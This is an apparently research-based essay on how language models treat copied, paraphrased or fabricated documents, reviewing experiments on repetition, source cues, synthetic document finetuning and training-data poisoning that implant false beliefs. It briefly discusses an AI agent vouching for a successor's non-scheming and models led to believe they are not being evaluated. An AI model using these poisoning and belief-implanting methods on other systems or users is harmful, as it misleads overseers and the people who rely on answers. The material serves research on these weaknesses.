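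Barnett argues that a source's claims about itself are no less credible than its other claims. A reader should believe either kind only as far as they already had reason to expect the source to be right. A statement of authenticity can therefore be good evidence if it comes from an office the reader has good reason to trust, but the reader must have that reason before opening the file.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains what is wrong with many checks of this kind. A king wants to know whether a jester called Giacomo is a ladies' man, and orders him to describe his conquests. Giacomo must tell the truth if he has had any, and invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear a long list of love affairs either way, so he learns nothing about Giacomo's past even if every story is true. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, because it could never have counted against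 the conclusion. Cross-checking ten documents is a similar exercise if their author made sure they would match.

The same problem could affect the use of AI to assess other AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). An error or motive that affected one paper could have affected all ten, so a reader who treats them as independent will be too confident that the successor is not scheming. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers leaves fewer to combine, but the reader then has to trust that agent's choice.

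Passing an outside check is evidence that a file is honest if a fabricated file would probably have failed. Suppose a public register records which inspectors have filed reports on which bridges, but not what they found. The reader consults the register directly, since a copy in the file could also be fabricated. If the register would match an honest file with probability 0.9 and a fabricated one with probability 0.01, a match raises the credence after ten unanimous reports from 0.08 to 0.74. The match makes a single author much less likely, which restores most of the ten reports' value as evidence.

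The reader can also check a prediction in the documents, such as one that engineers will close the bridge's north lane next Tuesday. Suppose the closure has probability 0.8 if the bridge failed and 0.04 if it passed, regardless of who wrote the file. If the closure happens, the reader's credence that the bridge failed rises from 0.08 to 0.63. Most of that support comes from the closure itself, which would have raised the credence from 0.05 to 0.51 without any file. A prediction of traffic on Tuesday would be useless, because it would come true whether or not the bridge had failed. A prediction that the author could arrange to fulfill would also be useless.

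### Does the cost of fabrication make a large file trustworthy?

One reasonable objection is that ten detailed and consistent documents are hard to fake. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that a persuasive case for a falsehood usually takes real work, and that people with ordinary resources often can't make one. A persuasive case is therefore more likely to exist if its conclusion is true, so it is some evidence even when the person making it chose the conclusion in advance.

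In the bridge calculation, f depends partly on how easy it is to fabricate a file. If the chance of a fabricated file is one in a million, ten unanimous reports give a credence of 0.997. The credence falls to 0.76 at one in 10,000, to 0.27 at one in 1,000, and to the 0.08 found earlier at one in 100. So the objection is correct when fabrication is rare enough. But if fabrication becomes easier and the chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the same ten documents go from fairly strong evidence to almost none.

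Language models have made this kind of fabrication quick and easy. One person can ask for an inspection log, an invoice, several letters and a newspaper report, each in a suitable style, and then have the model correct any contradictions. Length, detail and consistency were never proof of honesty, but they used to take more of a forger's time. The work a forgery would take is also a weaker reason to trust documents that come from someone with a great deal to gain.

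Large deceptions also used to need accomplices. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how likely a conspiracy with many participants is to fail over time, using figures estimated from known scandals. For illustration, suppose each participant independently has a 5% chance of exposing the scheme in a given year. Ten forgers then have about a 40% chance of being exposed that year, while a single forger has a 5% chance. Because one author can write ten documents under ten names, the number of names doesn't show how many people might reveal the deception.

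Computer scientists met this problem in networks that rely on many separate machines to guard against a few bad ones. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have about the same resources. The network could then give every identity a task at the same time, each requiring all of one participant's resources, so nobody could maintain several identities. Readers can't count on the people who write documents being limited in this way.

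A forger can easily make ten documents agree with one another, but it is much harder to make them agree with visitor records, weather data and a register that other people control. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification usually requires someone to verify identities by hand or in person, which can be slow and costly, and that the certifying authority must also detect and cancel stolen identities. This may be worthwhile for ten inspectors whose reports could close a bridge, but hardly for every page that a search returns.

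## Testing whether a model counts copies as confirmation

A model that handled documents correctly would give ten reprints of a report the same combined weight as the report itself. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of a document set at a time and recording how the model's answer changes. In most of the published tests, repetition greatly changed the models' answers. Some stronger models responded to signs of copying, but seldom by the right amount.

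### How to design the test

If researchers ask a model about a real bridge, its training data may already cover what happened there, so they can't tell how much of its answer came from the documents. They therefore write claims about invented people, places and publications. Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge claims about invented people without any reports, and each model accepted at most 1% of the lies. The models accepted far more of the same lies after reading reports, so the reports must have been the cause.

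A model given ten reprints of a report instead of one copy reads more text, sees the same sentences ten times and sees the names of ten outlets. To separate the effects of these differences, a researcher can pad a short file with unrelated reports, reword the copies, put them all under one outlet's name, or add a note about where they came from. The test should also include true claims, because otherwise a model that rejected every claim would appear perfectly safe.

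The researcher also needs to know the correct credence. For the ten reports about the bridge, it is 0.136 if all ten are reprints of one report and 0.9997 if they are independent. A model whose credence falls below 0.136 when told that the reports are reprints is also wrong, because one report is still evidence.

Partly dependent reports fall between these cases. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for k measurements whose errors are normally distributed, equally variable and correlated by an amount ρ. Together they are worth

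k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent measurements. Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8. An instruction to count them once would throw away some evidence, so a model can follow the instruction perfectly and still end up with the wrong credence.

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show how it uses them. *Whose Facts Win?* compared stated and actual preferences for 13 models and 15 pairs of source types, such as older and younger people. In 38 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the model stated a clear preference for one type but favored the other when it answered questions.

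### Four judges and 80 invented lies

Metales and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read reports of a claim and answered True or False. Copied reports differed only in the name of an invented outlet. The table gives the share of 80 lies about invented people that each model accepted.

| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
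|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 3 copies | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 copies | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 copies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 copies among 7 unrelated reports | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 copies, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 10 copies, with the same note | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

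Going from one report to three copies of it changed Llama's answer from False to True for 52 of the 80 lies, and phi4's for 55. Neither model changed any answer from True to False. Gemini Flash already answered True for almost every lie after a single report, so copies could change few of its answers. Gemini Pro changed from False to True for 22 lies and from True to False for 12, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

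A forced choice between True and False can hide changes in confidence, so Metales and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Unsure as a third answer. Gemini Pro answered True for 11% of the lies after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. So copies did affect Gemini Pro, mostly by moving its answers from Unsure to True. Phi4's share of True answers rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

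Llama and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three. There is no sign that either model did so because so many unanimous reports seemed suspicious, as they might to a careful reader. Llama's acceptance also fell when the added text was unrelated reports, so it may just perform worse on longer prompts. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop. Some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but excluding those raises its acceptance rate for ten copies only from 0.50 to 0.61.

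The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, as expected, since they knew only what the reports told them about these people. Their own knowledge made them more resistant to claims about real things, but repetition still made them more willing to accept both lies that contradicted known facts and genuine updates to known facts. Three copies raised Gemini Pro's acceptance of these lies from 0.06 to 0.16, and three different wordings raised it to 0.31. Its acceptance of genuine updates rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with three copies and to 0.41 with three different wordings.

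### Outlet names and notes about origin

In further tests with the same 80 lies, Metales and colleagues kept the number of reports at three and changed the outlets or the information about origin.

| The three reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Copies, falsely labeled as independent | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
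| Copies, with a table tracing them to one wire story | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Different wordings, labeled as rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Different wordings from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Llama accepted 71% of the lies when the copies carried three outlets' names and none when they carried only one. The text was the same, so Llama was evidently responding to the number of names. Both repetition and the number of outlets affected phi4. Since outlet names are easy to invent, neither model had a useful defense against fabrication.

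The note that all the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. Removing copies before these models read them should therefore help more than labeling them. With the note, Gemini Pro rejected every lie, but it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It had accepted 64% of lies after one unlabeled report and should have accepted about the same share when told that three copies amounted to one report, so the note seems to have worked as a general warning.

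The forced choice probably makes this look worse than it was. When Gemini Pro could answer Unsure, it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of the lies after a single report. With that option, its response to labeled copies was close to its response to one report, as it should have been. But a news filter that has to accept or reject each story would still have blocked true ones.

A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. Gemini Pro accepted more lies when they appeared in three different wordings than when they appeared as three identical copies labeled as independent, so the wording had more influence than the label. Attributing identical text to three rival news agencies made phi4 and Gemini Pro less likely to accept it, which is reasonable because rival agencies are unlikely to write the same sentences by chance.

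It is also reasonable, up to a point, for Gemini Pro to put more trust in reports that are worded differently, since identical texts are almost certainly copies and different ones might not be. But this doesn't show that the model can recognize independent reports, because one person could have written all three. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark for how models respond to conflicting evidence, likewise warns against treating a model's sensitivity to such cues as proof of good judgment.

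### A weak source that repeats itself

A repeated claim can also outweigh one from a more credible source. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 models with downloadable weights: four sizes of Qwen2.5, three of OLMo-2, three of Gemma 3, and three models from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series. Each model read two tables that described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and then chose between the two versions. The researchers recorded how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. They showed every pair in both orders because models often favor whichever answer comes first or last.

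Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. These preferences are plausible as rough guesses about credibility.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users in three ways.

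| Social media side | Average shift toward social media, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. The shift was almost as large when one user's table appeared twice as when two users agreed. Naming both users above a single table had far less effect than printing the table twice, though it conveyed the same agreement. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly to the number of people supporting the claim. The effect was even stronger when neither version had a source.

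Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining one of the smaller models worked much better. The models could only choose between fixed answers, without writing out any reasoning, so a model that works through the evidence first might do better.

### Paraphrases of real web pages

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied repetition using real web documents. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents supporting one answer or the other. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models a growing series of up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

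| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases than after reading different documents. But when a model did change its answer, it needed fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama, different documents were more persuasive in series of one or two, and paraphrases were more persuasive in longer series.

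These results are suggestive, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so many series of different documents may have been shorter than the series of paraphrases. The paraphrases, written by another language model, may have been clearer than ordinary web pages. Different web pages may also have copied from one another. And because the questions are about the real world, the models already favored some answers before reading the documents, which makes the documents' effect harder to isolate than it would be with questions about invented people.

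Repetition had less influence when a model started with one document on each side of the question, though this was consistent only for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking models to reason step by step barely changed their answers. Naphade also removed each document in turn to measure which one mattered most to Llama's answer. When asked to identify that document, Llama named the right one for only 26% of questions. A model's explanation of why it accepted a set of documents is therefore weak evidence of what influenced its answer.

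### Hints from sources declared to be useless

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* whether models adjust the weight they give a claim when a prompt states how reliable the claim's source is. They gave Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without a hint.

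All three models moved toward the suggested answer, whether or not it was correct. A professor's hint had the most influence, while hints from a friend and a dog had almost the same effect. For Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by seven or more.

Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma how often the source was right. Suppose it names the correct one of four answers with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. It names answer X with probability r if X is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if X is wrong. The likelihood ratio of the hint is therefore

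3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, the ratio is 1, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, it should count against the suggested answer. Yet both models moved toward the suggested answer when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, and even at 0%, where that answer was certain to be wrong.

The hint's stated accuracy had some effect, but far too little. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increases the likelihood ratio 361-fold, but the hint's actual effect on the odds increased only about 4-fold for Qwen and 1.5-fold for Gemma. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the odds of the suggested answer still rose by a typical factor of about 1.6.

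Both models understood a direct denial, moving away from X when the professor said that the answer was not X. They seem to have had more trouble using information about a source to decide how much weight to give its claim. Both models are very small, chosen because the experiment needed so many answers, and larger ones may use stated accuracies better. Hints from a user may also carry an expectation of agreement that a document in a file does not.

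### How a proposed answer displaces a model's own

Kawada and Kellis describe what happens when a message proposes an answer to a model that already leans toward another. Their evidence-integration law uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds after the message = w × log-odds before the message + push from the message

Here w is the weight of the model's earlier opinion. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1 and the push to be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

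In the bridge example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a credence of 0.05 to 0.136. But the model would raise it to 0.31 if w is 0.65, and to 0.62 if w is 0.20. Even a report with a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, would raise the credence to between 0.13 and 0.36, because the model would give too little weight to the low prior probability of a failure. The weight for documents about bridges might differ from the weight for arithmetic, but Kawada and Kellis also found weights well below 1 in word problems, logic puzzles and physics.

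The researchers measured w by recording the probability that a model gave to each possible answer before and after it saw a proposed one. The study covered twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families and more than ten million trials. Models kept less of their earlier opinion when the proposed answer was presented as a tool's output than when a user suggested it. They were also more likely to accept a user's wrong answer if the user said it came from a calculator, although the only evidence of a calculator was the user's claim.

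The models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer if they were already inclined to make the same mistake. When a message proposed a model's own most common wrong answer, the model adopted it in 65% to 99% of trials. A second source that tends to make the same errors as the model is therefore more likely to mislead it than one that makes equally many errors at random.

Kawada and Kellis also tested repeated messages, with a more encouraging result. Models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool's message but responded to a second message from a different channel that proposed the same answer. When the two messages were equally strong, the second typically had about 30% to 60% of the effect of the first. It should have had more effect if the sources were independent and less if the messages were copies, but the prompts did not establish which was the case.

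The discounting of exact repeats fits Llama's response to three copies from one outlet, but not the result in *Whose Facts Win?*, where a single user's repeated table changed every model's preference. The results may differ because a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem but has only the tables to go on when choosing between two invented birth dates. There is currently no simple rule for when a model will ignore repetition.

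### Models that reject an answer and then adopt it

A model might recognize a bad document when asked about it and still rely on it when answering a different question. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. In one set of trials, the models judged whether a proposed solution was valid. In another, they had to solve the puzzle after reading a message that proposed the same solution.

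When the models could show their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. But when solving the puzzles, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all the invalid solutions after having rejected them all.

The checking and solving trials were separate, so a model adopting a solution could not see its own rejection of it. The models failed to run the check without being asked. Most of them wrote very little working in related science problems, even when they were free to write more. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, and it adopted wrong answers at a rate of 45% in the shortest third of its responses and 21% in the longest third.

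Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with documents. They tested six models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, on material from three professional fields. The models could detect fabricated statistics when they examined them separately, but when they combined several sources into an estimate, they gave impossible confidence intervals as much weight as valid ones. Sources that read like careful analysis had more influence, whether or not their numbers made sense.

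A test that only measures whether a model can spot copies will overstate how well the model handles them. The researcher also has to measure whether spotting copies changes the model's conclusion.

### Can models do the calculation?

Models may make these errors because they can't apply Bayes' rule. The evidence for this varies greatly with the model and with whether it can reason before answering. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For the models whose results it lists in detail, the typical change in belief was only 30% to 48% of what the models' own likelihoods implied.

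This is the opposite of the overreaction that Kawada and Kellis found, but the tasks were very different. The earlier experiment measured how indirect evidence, such as a reader's taste in novels, changed models' guesses about the reader's favorite author, whereas Kawada and Kellis gave models a ready-made answer. Taken together, these results and the hint experiments suggest that models can be too easily swayed by a stated answer and yet not sensitive enough to how strongly the evidence supports it.

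*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested the calculation itself, using an invented world of proteins with unfamiliar names so that the models could not rely on memory. Each model received the starting probability of eight protein classes, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and a series of results. It then had to calculate the probability of every class given those results.

Without written reasoning, all five models tested made large errors and were much worse at identifying the protein than a program that used Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the program did. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the simulation's output. Once it could run code, its answers were nearly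 exact.

Several current models can therefore do the calculation when given the necessary numbers and tools. But the experiment supplied the likelihoods, and its results were conditionally independent by design, so the models never had to determine whether two results had the same origin.

Medical evidence poses this problem because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical claims along with a new passage from a trial that was already part of the evidence. The passage provided no independent support, but GPT-5.5 gave it too much weight in all 15 calls. The calls covered only three clinical cases, so they show that the error persists in a much stronger model than most of those in the copying experiments, but not how often it occurs.

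## Fabricated documents in training data and in search results

False documents can mislead a model during training or when a search places them in its context. When it answers, the model still has access to the documents only if they came from a search.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Researchers can closely study how fabricated training documents affect a model because they can write all the false documents themselves. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains an existing model further on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use it to test how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation, for example when it wrongly believes it is not being evaluated. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how thoroughly models absorb such claims, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B.

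1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that such a world might contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them in full and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the trained model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.
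4. They train the model to predict this text, much as its developers did in its original training.

One of the descriptions claims that financial traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios. It names Elena Marconi as the discoverer and cites an Oxford analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans from Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. These details support one another, but they all come from the same few paragraphs.

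The 40,000 documents provide no evidence, because their author would have written the same text whether or not the claim was true. They cost only about $80 per claim to produce, or $16 with a less expensive model.

### How firmly the models held the false claims

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how far a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds, one at a time in most experiments.

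| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Could a strict internal test tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | No |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Usually held | In two of five cases |
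| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often brittle | Yes |

The tasks tested whether models would apply the false claims, not just repeat them. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. SDF models used the false claims in all three types of task, though less reliably when the claims contradicted basic knowledge.

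The challenges included telling the model that its recent training was false and that it should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim only in a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) often gave it up under such pressure, but SDF models mostly did not, and some tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but the model still settled on 450°F. Across the claims in that experiment, models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

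For the internal tests, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most SDF claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The stricter test in the table implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, then searched for any single direction in its activity that would distinguish the false ones. This identified all the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but none of the events from after the training data ended. Even when a probe can distinguish the false claims, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves them, since the probe may have detected some quirk of the generated text.

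SDF was less effective when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. SDF tended to work better when the original model had found the false answer more probable, and this prior probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. It is reasonable for a model's prior to matter in this way, but a prior can only slow the effect of worthless documents, and it barely slowed it for plausible claims.

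Larger models offered no protection. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, they held the claims as strongly as smaller ones or more so.

### Which features of the documents mattered

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor set that contradicted the described world in places, supported the claim vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents to improve a different feature each time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

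Consistency and repetition are hard to separate in this experiment. An edit that removes a contradiction may also add another sentence supporting the claim, so some of the apparent benefit of consistency could come from repetition.

A second set of revisions changed who was making the claim. Claude replaced the invented people and institutions with famous, credible ones in one version and believable fictional ones in another, and removed every affiliation in a third. None of these changes noticeably affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text and often left it sounding generic.

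This contrasts with *Whose Facts Win?*, in which the named source of a table in the context affected which version models preferred. An earlier study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggested that models learn during training to give more weight to sources that look reliable. But when all 40,000 documents support the same claim, a model has no conflicting sources to compare them with, and the effect of a famous name may be too small to detect.

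Training on more varied documents spread the claim more widely through the model's answers. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply it to its indirect consequences. The varied documents spanned dozens of genres but still had a single origin.

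Models also came to believe claims when the same documents were repeated. When the amount of training stayed fixed, models that repeatedly read a much smaller set believed the more plausible claims just as strongly. Cutting 40,000 different documents to 2,000 did weaken belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, with belief in one of them falling from 80% to 50%. Ordinary training text also contains many copies. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet.

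### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues tried adding a warning to each document. The short version was a line at the top stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and the longer version also listed the false parts. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the models easily recognized the labeled documents as false when asked directly. The unmodified Llama model also rated most of the unlabeled documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

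Training the model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true did not make it believe them. When tested without that instruction, it answered according to the real facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to play a part without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

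Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make one model treat any claim placed in a special slot in its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers would not need a new SDF run for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in that slot before each document, and then tested it on claims it had never seen.

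The original model often answered as if a claim in the slot were true, but it nearly always said that the claim came from the prompt. It used the claim without attributing it to the prompt in only 9% of answers to simple questions. That figure rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. The trained models gave up the claims more readily under pressure than ordinary SDF models did. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's habit of distinguishing what it reads in its prompt from what is true depends on its training, and that further training can remove it.

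Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. Ordinary SDF on a single false claim made models worse at telling the difference, while the new method preserved most of this ability. Training on a fabricated world may therefore do some damage beyond implanting the intended claim.

### Repeated falsehoods without an elaborate world

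SDF puts each claim in detailed context, but simple repetition can also change a model's answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established facts. Some statements were correct and others were plausible but wrong, such as "the fastest animal is the tiger". The researchers varied how much of the text was made up of wrong statements, and wrote both kinds in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

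| Share of statements that were false | Share of the model's answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

A further 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version, and that share changed little. So the false statements mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones instead of making the models less certain. If about 30% of answers matched neither version, the false version made up roughly 10% of the remaining answers when it was a tenth of the text, and 43% when it was half. The models' answers seem to have followed the proportions in the text, and knowing the right answers beforehand seems to have helped little. However, the new training text contained only these statements, which is far from how developers usually update a model.

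Even a model that gives the false answer every time it is asked directly may not act on it consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false claims, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, using 1,000 statements per claim. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did after the models were trained on matching true statements.

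Part of that gap comes from the game's design, since the rule corrects any single wrong answer. The claims also contradicted basic knowledge and were bare statements, without the variety that helped SDF claims spread. Checking a model's answer to a direct question can exaggerate damage, but it can also miss it. After half as much training, the smallest model still favored the true capital for some facts when asked directly, yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one.

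Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real rumor. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson.

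The models often repeated the false story without the number 183. In another test, posts that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the misleading wording about arrests still produced the false story. A developer who checked only for the wrong number would have missed this.

### The predictability hypothesis

These results may occur because training rewards a model for predicting text, and a consistent falsehood is as predictable as a truth. Part of this hypothesis follows from arithmetic, and researchers can test the rest.

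During training, a model receives a penalty of −log₂ q for each piece of text, where q is the probability it gave that piece. Suppose the training text answers every problem in a set twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. If the wrong answers all follow one false rule, the model does best by giving each answer a probability of 1/2, so the penalty is 1 bit for either answer. If each wrong answer is instead picked at random from twelve possibilities, the model does best by giving the true answer a probability of 1/2 and each possible false answer 1/24. The penalty for a false answer is then 4.6 bits, and the true answer is far more probable than any single false one.

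Lewis's argument about unreliable witnesses also relied on there being many possible falsehoods. In both cases, half the probability goes to falsehood, but when the errors are scattered, that half is split twelve ways. A model could therefore give mostly true answers without preferring truth, but it would lose that advantage once the errors agreed with one another.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training adds any preference beyond this. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that only copied the proportions in its training text would score 50%.

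Models with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution in 59% of comparisons when the errors in their training data were random, but in only 49% when the errors followed one consistent false rule. For models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the figures were about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a consistent rule. The models therefore had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but no preference for them over a coherent false system. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions themselves, those trained with random errors got 53% right and those trained with the false rule got 36%. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions in the training data, models favored it in 72% of comparisons.

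Other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which training favors whatever is easiest to describe. If that were right, models should prefer the truth more strongly over a complicated false rule than over a simple one. Krestnikov lengthened a false rule in steps, from one stored number to 64, and the models' preference for the truth did not increase. He withdrew his earlier claims that the effect comes from compression. The simplest rule in that series was also consistent, yet the models preferred the correct solution to it 56% of the time, and Krestnikov has no established explanation for this exception.

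He also varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. When a visible digit in the problem determined the error, the correct solution's share fell to 43–45%. The drop fits the hypothesis if the models were moving toward the false system, but they may just have become less confident in the correct answer.

Next-token training may also reward a model for tracking truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a small model trained on artificial data first memorized facts and then developed an internal signal for whether a statement was true. Such a signal improves prediction if texts with one falsehood are likely to contain others.

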